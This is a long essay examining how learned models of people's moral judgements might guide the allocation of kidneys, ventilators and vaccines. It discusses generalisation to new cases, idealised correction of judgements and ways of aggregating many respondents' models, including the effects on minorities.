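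Researchers could compare survey answers with real decisions by questioning transplant teams when a kidney is offered. Each team would record what it planned to do and why, and which of the patients near the top of the list it thought should get the kidney if the rules left the choice open. Where the plan and the judgement differed, the team's reasons might show whether a rule, a medical worry or fear of blame explained the difference. Months later, the same people could judge the case again from an anonymous description, mixed in with invented cases. If their answers changed more than they do when people judge an invented case twice, the real stakes would be a likely cause, though the team's extra knowledge of the patient could be another.

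## Whether a learned model holds for new cases, resources and people

A hospital that used a model of people's judgements would mostly apply it to patients whom no survey had described. A case can be new in at least five ways, and the usual test, on a randomly held-back share of answers (a random split), covers only one. The table gives an example of each for a respondent who has judged V1 and similar pairs.

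| What is new | Example | Does a random split test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The combination of features | A patient with two children, one conviction and nine years on the list | Yes |
| A feature | One of the patients is pregnant | No |
| The resource | A ventilator or a dose of vaccine | No |
| The scale | A policy for 1,000 kidneys | No |
| The population | Respondents in another country | No |

A random split tests a model only on new combinations of the same features, because the held-back comparisons come from the same survey. They involve the same resource and respondents, and still one pair of patients at a time. Researchers who pool everyone's answers can hold back whole respondents instead, but those respondents joined the survey the same way as everyone else.

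### New combinations and new features

Even new combinations can be hard to predict. For *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, Mohsin, Kang and colleagues (2022) asked 673 people on Mechanical Turk who should get the only life jacket on a plane about to crash. Seven features described each passenger, including age, health, income, dependents and the chance of surviving without the jacket. Each respondent ranked the passengers within 17 groups of two to four, which gives 30 pairwise comparisons.

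The researchers fitted five kinds of model to each person's answers about life jackets. The models matched 78% to 90% of the answers they had learned from, but only 62% to 65% of the held-back ones. The most flexible model, a neural network with two hidden layers, fell from 90% to 64%. In the kidney comparisons that Cousins and colleagues analysed, a weighted sum predicted about 90% of held-back answers, probably partly because the kidney models learned from more than 230 answers per person, compared with about 24 for the life jackets.

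Collecting more answers to the same survey doesn't help with features that no case mentions. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, show how easily researchers can miss an important feature. In June 2020 they asked 525 people in the UK to list the features that ought to count when a hospital has too few ventilators for its COVID-19 patients. Only 3% named pregnancy, and 5% named waiting time. Later that year, the researchers showed 30 features to another 505 people, of whom 86% said that pregnancy should count in a patient's favour and 84% said the same about a long wait.

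If the researchers had built cases only from the features people named most often, they would have left out two, including pregnancy, that nearly everyone accepted when asked. Testing the model on a random held-out subset of those cases would not have revealed the omission, because none of the patients in it would have been pregnant either. Some features can't be anticipated. Neither survey asked about vaccination because there was no vaccine yet, but Chan and colleagues suspect that people would later have counted refusing one against a patient.

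A new feature can also share a name with one the model has learned. The row for crimes in V1 covers only violent crimes. If a hospital entered a fraud conviction there, it would get a prediction based on judgements about violent crime. In the UK survey, 46% of people said that a past violent crime should count against a patient, but only 21% said so of a serious non-violent crime.

### Another resource and higher stakes

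Direct tests of transfer between resources are hard to find. Such a test would involve training a model on people's judgements about one resource and checking it against the same people's judgements about another. Hosseini and colleagues changed the resource in their cases about blame from kidneys to lung cancer treatment and hip replacement, and the language models behaved much as before. But no people answered the new versions, so the results don't show whether human judgements would also have stayed the same.

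Separate surveys give some reason to doubt that a model learned for one resource holds for another. In the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, people strongly favoured a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old. In the second ventilator survey, only 21% of people thought being older should count against a patient, and the average answer slightly favoured the older patient (0.47 on a scale from −3 to +3). A model that applied the kidney weight for age to ventilators might therefore get even the direction of age's effect wrong.

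The comparison is rough because the surveys took place in different countries and used different questions. The kidney respondents chose between two patients without knowing how long either would live. The ventilator respondents rated one feature at a time, and life expectancy was a separate item.

Resources also differ in how much is at stake. *Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) varied the stakes in a story about a doctor at an urgent care centre with ten patients in line. For some participants, the patients' symptoms ranged from low to medium severity, and for others, from medium to high. The first patient in line was less sick than the sickest patient by the same amount in both versions. In another story, a man named Hank is offered money by a stranger to paint his neighbours' front doors blue without asking them. The table shows how acceptable people found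 each action on a scale from 1 to 7, with 50 people in each condition.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line first | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away ($50,000 or $5 million) | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Accept the stranger's offer | 4.4 | 5.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that people follow a simple rule when little is at stake and reason with more effort when the stakes are high. But they infer the effort from people's answers. They didn't measure thinking time or put anyone under time pressure, though they suggest both as future tests. In the medical story, people may have thought equally hard in both conditions but cared more about a step from medium to high severity than about one from low to medium.

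Either explanation is a problem for a weighted sum, because its predictions depend only on differences between patients. If every patient's severity rises by the same amount, the predictions stay the same. A model fitted to the milder cases would therefore predict that the patient at the front of the line has as strong a claim in the serious ones. Researchers could fit a curve to severity instead of a straight line, but they would need answers about serious cases to know its shape. A survey about a less urgent resource, such as hip replacements, might not provide them.

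### From one pair to a thousand patients

Someone can accept every individual decision made under a rule and still reject the overall result. Suppose a respondent thinks that age should not count, but that a patient with dependent children should come first when two patients are otherwise alike. A thousand patients in their forties and a thousand over 65 are waiting for 1,000 kidneys. Of the younger patients, 60% have dependent children, compared with 10% of the older patients, and the two groups are alike in everything else she cares about.

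Her rule gives kidneys to all 700 patients with children. If a lottery distributes the other 300 among the 1,300 patients without children, the younger group gets about 692 kidneys in total and the older group about 308. This favours the younger patients by more than two to one, which she never intended. She would have had no hint of this from a survey that drew patients' ages and whether they had children independently at random.

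Repetition can also turn a slight preference into a strict rule. With the invented weight of 0.4 per child, a respondent picks a patient with one child over an otherwise identical patient with none 60% of the time. A program that always picks the patient with the higher score would choose the parent every time, so over 1,000 such decisions, parents would get all 1,000 kidneys instead of about 600. We can't tell from her answers to single pairs which outcome she would prefer.

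In *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023) model judgements about whole sequences of allocations. They assume that people's views on who should get a share next can depend on who has already had one and on how each policy would affect different groups. One of their examples is a New Orleans hospital that could not evacuate all its patients after a storm. Over several days, the staff went from favouring the most vulnerable patients to favouring those likely to benefit most.

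In the model, each group has a weight w and a cap c. If x is the share of the group that has received a cure, the group contributes

w × min(x, c)

to the total score, where min means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 0.5 and a cap of 40%, while the elderly have a weight of 0.3 and a cap of 90%. Curing another 1% of caregivers adds 0.005 to the score, and curing another 1% of the elderly adds 0.003. Caregivers therefore come first until 40% of them have had the cure. After that, curing more of them adds nothing, and the elderly come first. A Bradley-Terry model then compares the gains from two policies to predict which one a respondent will choose.

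The researchers tried this with 33 people on Mechanical Turk, who imagined a deadly epidemic with one effective cure and too few doses. Each person answered 20 questions comparing two policies over three phases. In each phase, the doses went to one of six overlapping groups: the elderly, the medically vulnerable, caregivers, people who had followed public-health advice, military personnel, and essential workers. The numbers in each group who would be cured, die or remain at risk came from a simulated population of 10,000 adults. Participants wrote a short justification for each choice.

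When few people had been cured, participants most often put caregivers first. As the share of people cured rose, they shifted priority towards people who had followed public-health advice, the elderly and essential workers. Military personnel started slightly ahead of essential workers and the medically vulnerable but soon fell to last place.

Chen and colleagues conclude that people's preferences depend on past allocations and expected effects, though they do not claim statistical significance with such a small sample. They also note that the average value of further cures fell as more of a group was cured. But their formula allows only a constant or falling value, so this pattern is not independent evidence. The formula also can't represent the view that a group's claim grows stronger the longer others pass it over. It counts only cures, although participants also saw projected deaths.

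The researchers found that the fitted preferences were consistent with the written justifications. A stronger test would compare how well a model with the caps and a model whose weights never change predict held-back answers.

Another approach is to show people the results of a policy instead of individual patients. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, used British data from 2020 to simulate 25 rules for giving critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. Each rule ranked patients by age and days spent waiting. The 193 participants saw how many years of life a policy would save, how many patients would survive, and each age group's chances of survival and of getting a bed. They could see a two-to-one gap between age groups before choosing a policy.

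Participants answered ten questions chosen at random and ten chosen by an algorithm that tries to find a policy the person will like reasonably well even if its estimates of their priorities are off. They then chose between the policies recommended from each set of answers. Of the 155 people with a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 61 chose the other. Johnston and colleagues report this difference of 33 people out of 155 as a 21% improvement, which is not a measure of accuracy. They do not claim that the recommended policy was anyone's favourite.

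The participants may also have missed much of what they were shown. They took 6.5 minutes on average to compare 21 pairs of policies with 14 figures per policy, or less than 20 seconds per pair to compare 28 numbers. Judging policies avoids the problem of unexpected totals, but people must absorb far more at once than with V1.

Neither experiment asked the same people to judge individual patients, so neither measures how far their rules for judging pairs differ from the policies they would choose. Researchers could measure this by applying each respondent's fitted rule to a thousand simulated patients, showing her who got the kidneys, and asking whether she would change anything.

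### Another population

Respondents in one survey may have little in common with the people a policy affects. In the study by Johnston and colleagues, 78% of participants were under 40 and 61% were men. The ventilator surveys matched the UK population for age and gender, but the second ran between two waves of infection, and Chan and colleagues suspect that participants thought hospitals were under less pressure than the official guidelines assumed. The same people might have answered differently a few months earlier.

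Some broad patterns seem to hold across populations. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad et al., 2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. People in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, but this doesn't mean they were equally willing to accept any one of them.

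The dilemmas in the study were not about allocation, and agreement on the order of three sacrifices is weak evidence about eight features of a patient. If the same did hold for those features, a ranking learned in one country might apply in another even if the weights did not. That could be enough for a program that uses judgements only to break ties, like the adapted kidney exchange, but a program that trades years of life against years of waiting would need new data for the weights.

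### Whether reasons transfer better than choices

A stated reason can show why a feature matters, so it may apply to cases the survey never covered. If a respondent says she favours younger patients because they will live longer with the kidney, a modeller has some idea of how she would judge a 70-year-old with excellent prospects, or how she would allocate a ventilator.

The ventilator surveys offer indirect support. In the first, 81% of people listed age as relevant, and 64% of the explanations for age were about medical matters such as life expectancy and the prospect of recovery. If people use age mainly as a sign of these medical factors, it should matter less when they can rate life expectancy separately. That fits the second survey, where few people counted age itself against a patient. But different people answered the two surveys, and some may have favoured older patients because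 COVID-19 was more dangerous for them.

The main objection is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's *holism* about reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one context may count for nothing, or even count against it, in another. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but it stops being one if the borrower learns that he stole the book from a library. Likewise, a respondent who sincerely says that waiting time matters for kidneys has not committed herself to the same view about ventilators.

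Defenders of general principles can reply that she left out part of her reason. The full reason for returning the book was that it belonged to the lender, and that reason doesn't apply to a stolen book. This may be right, but it doesn't help a modeller much, because people rarely write out their full reasons. Most people who listed dependents in the first ventilator survey did not explain why. One of the justifications that Chen and colleagues quote reads, in full, "Large number of elderly and medically vulnerable are cured", which names two groups without explaining why they matter. Another participant objected to giving the cure to people with less of their lives ahead of them, a reason that is much easier to apply to a new case.

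Researchers can also try to learn from data how context changes judgements. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) groups scenarios into clusters and uses a language model to extract the features of each. Its average alignment rate in generalisation tests was 0.57 to 0.63, roughly twice that of language models making the predictions directly. The study is not about allocation, so it does not show whether the method would work for patients.

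Results from the Life Jacket survey offer some support for using stated importance, though they don't test transfer. After making their choices, participants scored each feature from 0 to 10 for importance. Mohsin and colleagues turned these scores into a strict ranking of features and tested how well it reproduced the participants' own answers. It matched 65% of them, about the same as models trained on choices matched on held-back answers. The figure is somewhat inflated because they used the same answers to work out which direction each feature counted in, such as whether a person favoured the young or the old.

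### Dependents in kidney and vaccine allocation

Suppose three respondents pick B in V1 because of B's three children. One says that the children would lose a parent. Another says that people who raise children have earned some help. The third writes only that "B has kids". A model fitted to their choices might give all three respondents a weight of 0.4 per child.

Now they have to decide who should be vaccinated first in an epidemic, and the parents are young and healthy. The table uses invented risks to show how much difference the resource makes to the first respondent's reason.

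| | Kidney | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's chance of dying without it | 40% | 0.2% |
| Parent's chance of dying with it | 10% | 0.02% |
| Children spared the loss of a parent, per 1,000 parents with three children each | 900 | 5.4 |

If a vaccine lowers an older person's chance of dying from 5% to 0.5%, then 1,000 doses for older people prevent 45 deaths. The same doses given to parents prevent 1.8 deaths and spare 5.4 children the loss of a parent. Even if the first respondent counts a child's loss of a parent as heavily as a death, her reason now supports vaccinating the older people. The second respondent has no such ground for changing his mind, because he thinks parents have earned help whatever their risk. A model that carried over the weight of 0.4 would predict that both still favour parents. The stated reasons at least show that the two may now choose differently, but nobody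 can tell from "B has kids" what the third respondent would choose.

Vaccines also raise considerations that kidneys do not. If the vaccine stops people from passing on the infection, a dose for a parent may protect the children directly. The first respondent might then put parents first after all, for a reason she had no occasion to mention when judging V1. A stated reason is therefore only a partial guide to judgements about a new resource. It can show which facts to look up, such as the parent's risk of dying, but not how she will weigh a fact she has never had to consider.

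An experiment could test how much stated reasons help a model predict judgements about a new resource. Several hundred people would judge 100 pairs of kidney patients and write a reason after 20 of them, chosen at random. Two weeks later, the same people would judge who should get the last dose of a vaccine. One model would apply the weights learned from each person's kidney judgements unchanged. In a second model, readers who had not seen the vaccine answers would adjust those weights using the person's reasons and the facts about the vaccine.

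The comparison should use vaccine cases for which the two models pick different patients, so that exactly one model matches each choice. If 200 people each judged ten such pairs and the model with reasons matched 60% of the 2,000 answers, adding reasons would have improved prediction over weights alone. As with language models, the readers should also predict choices from a different respondent's reasons, to check whether they succeed just by knowing what most people think about vaccines.

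A study could test the objection from holism by changing the facts one at a time. In one version of the vaccine cases, a parent without a dose would be as likely to die as a parent without a kidney, and the vaccine would not stop the infection from spreading. If the first respondent then favoured parents as strongly as she did for kidneys, her reason would have the same force in both contexts, and only the facts would have differed. If she did not, the new context might have changed how much the children mattered to her, or her stated reason might never have guided her choices.

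To tell these apart, researchers could give her kidney cases in which the parent can safely stay on dialysis for years. If she favoured that parent as strongly as before, she probably didn't make her original choice out of fear that the children would lose a parent. If her preference weakened, as her reason implies it should, but the high-risk vaccine cases still didn't restore it, that would be good evidence that the same consideration counts differently for vaccines.

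## Which judgements a model should copy

Even if a model predicted every answer a respondent would give, its designers would still have to decide which answers a hospital should follow. Rogowski and John (2024), in *Preferences as fairness judgments*, compare a purely predictive model of people's choices to a formula for the movement of a falling leaf. The formula may be accurate, but nobody can use it to work out where the leaf ought to land. To turn predicted choices into an allocation rule, designers need a moral premise that more survey data can't supply, for instance that a hospital ought to do what most people would choose.

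### Correcting judgements before using them

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg assume that people's judgements deserve more trust once researchers have corrected them for ignorance, confusion and bias. The corrected answer is an *idealised judgement*, the one a person would give without those errors. They take the idea partly from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They also draw on philosophers who judge an act by how an *ideal observer*, someone informed, rational and impartial, would react to it.

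Their method begins with a survey that asks the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features should influence who gets a kidney and which should not. The researchers merge duplicate answers, clarify vague ones, and add features that ethicists consider relevant but respondents left out. New respondents then check the list, and their answers show which features people accept, reject or dispute. In the team's early surveys, almost everyone accepted urgency and waiting time as factors, and the vast majority rejected race, religion and wealth. Most also accepted past drinking as a factor. Respondents disagreed about whether dependents and violent crime should count, and both matter in V1.

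Next, the researchers collect judgements on cases where the features conflict and fit a model to each person's answers. They then estimate how those answers would change without the three kinds of error.

- For ignorance, they give people different amounts of information and measure how much their judgements shift.
- For confusion, they describe patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the extra detail may have confused them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the other features may instead have changed how much this one ought to count.
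- For bias, they leave out features such as race, then check whether others, such as postal codes, bring it back in indirectly. To run this check they need to know each patient's race, although the model must not use it to rank patients.

Finally, researchers can combine the individual models into a model of a group, though Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave open how.

They present these corrections as rough suggestions, and they had not tested all of them. One difficulty is that an experiment comparing informed and uninformed groups measures only an average effect. If 30% more people choose A in the informed group, researchers know how the public's verdict would shift, but not which individuals would switch. To correct one surgeon's model, researchers would have to give her the information and ask her again.

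### Removing a feature from V1

With the invented weights used earlier, the model narrowly picks B in V1. The table shows what happens if the designers decide that one feature is a bias and set its weight to zero.

| Feature removed | A's lead over B | Probability of choosing A | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | 0.475 | B |
| Child dependents | +1.1 | 0.75 | A |
| Obesity | +0.5 | 0.62 | A |
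| Alcoholic drinks | −0.6 | 0.35 | B |
| Violent crimes | −1.3 | 0.21 | B |

Calling the penalty for obesity a prejudice moves the kidney from B to A. So does ruling that counting dependents is unfair to people without children. Whoever lists the biases can therefore decide who gets the kidney, even if the list looks like a technical correction.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want people to decide for themselves, through the survey question about what should not count. They say the aim is to help people apply their own standards, since nearly everyone already criticises other people's moral judgements as ignorant or biased. This works well for race, which almost nobody wants to count, but badly for dependents. If 60% of the public would exclude dependents and a respondent belongs to the other 40%, deleting the weight she gives them imposes other people's standard on her. If the researchers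 follow each person's own list instead, her model includes dependents and her neighbour's leaves them out, so whoever combines the two models still has to resolve the disagreement.

Researchers can use a participant's stated reason to choose an appropriate correction. If she counts obesity against patient A because surgery might fail, they can tell her that the expected benefit and the risk of rejection are the same for both patients, and ask again. If she blames A for being obese, they can tell her about genetic causes, but she may still hold A partly responsible. Calling that remaining blame a bias would be a moral claim, which the researchers would have to defend on moral grounds.

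### Replies to objections

Many people are horrified by the idea of AI deciding who lives and who dies, even if they accept AI that diagnoses diseases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest two possible reasons. People may think that moral questions, unlike diagnoses, have no objectively correct answer, or that a machine can't know what it is like to be a patient fighting to stay alive. They reply that a computer can model human moral concerns whether or not those concerns are universal or objectively correct. This answers the first worry better than the second, because a patient may want someone who understands what is at stake to make the decision.

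They also deny that they want to replace doctors. Their surgeon, woken at 3 a.m., would make her own choice and then consult a model trained on hundreds of her earlier judgements and corrected for error. She could be more confident if its answer matched hers, and would have reason to think again or call the ethics committee if it didn't. This could protect her from mistakes due to tiredness. It would help less against a lasting prejudice that the correction had missed, because the model would have learned it from her.

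Critics fear that people who rely on such a system will lose their skill at moral judgement and fail to notice its mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say these dangers are overblown and outweighed by the benefits. They hope people will use moral AI the way drivers use GPS. Unlike a driver, who learns on arrival whether the directions were right, a surgeon may never learn whether she chose the right patient.

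### When a respondent changes her mind

Correcting a judgement is harder when the respondent has judged the same case differently at different times, as people often do when the case is difficult. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a model should follow the earlier judgement, the later one, their average, or neither.

Suppose a respondent's penalty for obesity falls from 0.3 per level in her first session to zero in her last, while her other weights stay at the invented values. A model of the first session picks B in V1, and a model of the last picks A. Averaging the two models gives a penalty of 0.15 and a probability of 0.55 for A. The averaged model picks A, but it uses a mild penalty that she may never have thought right.

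Which answers the model should copy depends on why a participant's answers changed. If she worked out what she believes by making choices, the model should follow her later answers, and Keswani and colleagues cite methods that give recent choices more weight. If she was tired by the last session, her earlier answers are the better guide. If her view never changed and she made random slips, averaging her answers is best because the slips tend to cancel out. If she has not formed a view yet, researchers could show her more cases and wait.

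A survey respondent may also be indifferent between two patients. Boerstler and colleagues observe that the patients will not be indifferent, and so want models to represent the respondent's indifference openly. A hospital could then hold a lottery or ask a committee, instead of treating an arbitrary pick as her moral view. Boerstler and colleagues also argue that policies on such serious matters should not rest on surveys that never test whether answers change.

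Stated reasons also allow a model to follow the better-reasoned judgement. Suppose the respondent first wrote that A's obesity makes surgery riskier, and later that obesity is often genetic. Researchers can check both facts. But the second reason supports A only if we accept the moral principle that people should not lose out because of something they can't control. Researchers who prefer the later answer because they share this principle are replacing her judgement with their own.

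Researchers could use only narrower tests, such as whether a participant's reason relies on false information or ignores a feature she considers important. If she has given two different answers, they could then show her both with their reasons, without saying which came first, and ask which she stands by. Even these tests favour people who explain themselves well, though someone who writes only "it seemed fairer" may have thought just as hard.

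### Averaging models or letting them vote

A hospital's policy has to take account of many people's judgements, so designers need a way to combine the models of those judgements. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) did this for self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. They used about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, about 14 per person. Their method fits a model to each person's answers, merges these into one summary model, and uses that to predict how the population would rank the options in a new dilemma. A voting rule then picks one of the options. They intend the method only for cases that neither engineering nor the law has settled.

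Voting rules often produce different winners, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule hardly matters in their system. The option with the highest score in the summary model wins, or at least ties, under all the common rules. The important decision therefore comes earlier, when they settle people's disagreements by averaging the weights in each person's model to form the summary model.

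Averaging can give a different result from letting each model vote. In the example below, three respondents judge V1. All three share the invented weights for drinking and obesity, which together put A behind by 0.1, but they differ on children and crime.

| | Weight per child | Penalty per violent crime | A's lead over B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.5 | A |
| Respondent 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 | A |
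| Respondent 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −2.7 | B |
| Average of the weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 | B |

A majority vote gives the kidney to A by two to one. Averaging the weights gives it to B, because the third respondent's large weight on children overrides the mild preferences of the other two. That may seem fair if she cares more than they do, but her weights may be large only because she answers more consistently, and it isn't obvious that consistent people deserve more influence.

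A narrow majority can be unreliable too. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' repeated cases, 53% of answers favoured the same patient, but people gave their own usual answer only 86% of the time. The same people might have favoured a different patient if surveyed again.

Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument by Conitzer and others that combining many people's views can cancel out individuals' moral mistakes. This applies to mistakes that differ from person to person. If most respondents share a prejudice, neither averaging nor voting will remove it.

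### Ranking food charities

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, keeps people's models separate until the vote. They developed it with an American non-profit whose volunteers deliver donated food. According to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), the researchers fitted models to 18 people drawn from donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. The models scored hundreds of potential recipients using eight features, including travel time, neighbourhood poverty, and weeks since the organisation last received food.

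In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the rankings are combined using the *Borda rule*, which gives a recipient one point for every other recipient ranked below them.

The Borda rule uses more of each ranking than a vote for first place, but the result can depend on an option that has no chance of winning. Suppose three people rank kidney patients in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A gets six points, B gets seven and C gets two, so B wins. If C leaves the waiting list, A beats B by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A hospital using this rule would have to explain to A why C's presence on the list meant that B got the kidney.

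### What happens to minorities

The third respondent in the V1 example got her way through averaging, but minorities do less well over many cases. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population of two groups whose members all share their group's weights. They treated each set of weights as a direction in space, so that the angle between two directions measures disagreement. Groups at 0° agree on every case, and groups at 180° agree on none. Their formulas give these results for a minority of 30%, if everyone reports their weights honestly:

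| Angle between the groups | Cases on which they agree | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 67% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 17% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it loses most heavily when the groups disagree most. A majority vote on each case would be even worse for the minority, because it would lose every dispute.

People may also misreport their weights to influence the average. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always exaggerate its position just enough to cancel the minority's influence. In any stable outcome, where neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. If the groups are nearly equal in size and strongly opposed, no stable outcome exists in their model. They assume that people state their weights directly and know how others will report. A survey respondent would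 have to distort dozens of comparisons to have the same effect, so manipulation is probably harder in practice.

Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight leaves individuals no reason to lie, but in their two-group population the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the model of one randomly chosen person also removes the reason to lie, and gives the minority its proportional share on average. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance. If a hospital drew one person to set its whole policy, a minority of 30% would have a 30% chance of deciding everything. If it drew a new person for every kidney, two patients in the same position could get different treatment because it had drawn different people.

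*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) responds to Feffer and colleagues' concerns by using voting rules meant to give groups a fair share of influence over a series of decisions. Each model votes separately instead of having its weights averaged with the others'. The researchers tested the idea on Moral Machine data, using one model per country instead of one per person. If used to allocate kidneys, such a rule would be fair to the people whose models vote, but not necessarily to the patients, because a patient who is passed over gains nothing when the people who supported her win a later decision.

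### Evidence or authority

Rogowski and John object to aggregating preferences at all, however good the voting rule. They write about which treatments public insurers should cover, so their argument applies only indirectly to choices between patients. They point out that a popular judgement can be unjust, for example when it discriminates against people with disabilities. An average may also describe a view that nobody holds. In the three-person example, one child and one violent crime are equally important under the averaged weights, though none of the respondents sees them that way. People who have long gone without care may have learned to expect little, so they may ask for less than they could fairly claim.

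They doubt that correcting preferences would solve this. Deciding which preferences are rational requires value judgements, and researchers can't observe what someone would want under ideal conditions. Correcting preferences would also cost more and take more of respondents' time than an ordinary survey.

Rogowski and John would instead have patients, doctors, insurers, elected policymakers and experts discuss the criteria and agree on weights. A survey would then test whether the wider population holds similar views, for example by checking whether the agreed weights are acceptably close to those of two-thirds of the public. If they were not, the group would have to justify the difference. The proposal still needs pilot studies. Rogowski and John concede that people in a weak position may accept bad terms because no agreement would be worse. They also expect consensus to be less likely the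 more a rule disadvantages particular groups. This is a serious problem for kidney allocation, since Patient A in V1, for example, has little reason to agree to a rule that counts obesity against patients.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can reply that they treat people's judgements only as evidence of what is right, and hold that even idealised judgements can be wrong. If a committee learned that most well-informed people would count dependents, it would have a reason to consider doing so, but it could still refuse because it thought the rule unfair to childless patients.

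This reply answers the charge of confusing what is popular with what is just, but it doesn't explain why the judgements are good evidence. Researchers can check a medical test against what later happens to patients, but they have no similar check on moral judgements about who should get a kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that an ideal observer should know what is wrong if anyone does. That supports their method only if the corrections bring people's judgements close to those of an ideal observer, and researchers are unlikely to correct a prejudice they share with nearly all their respondents.

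Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also give the public some right to have its values represented, because it pays for public hospitals. This right would presumably hold even when the public was mistaken, but they do not say how far it extends. It might entitle a majority to have dependents counted, but few people would accept the same for wealth. Rogowski and John's proposal gives the public a more limited role, because a committee could depart from the survey results if it explained why.
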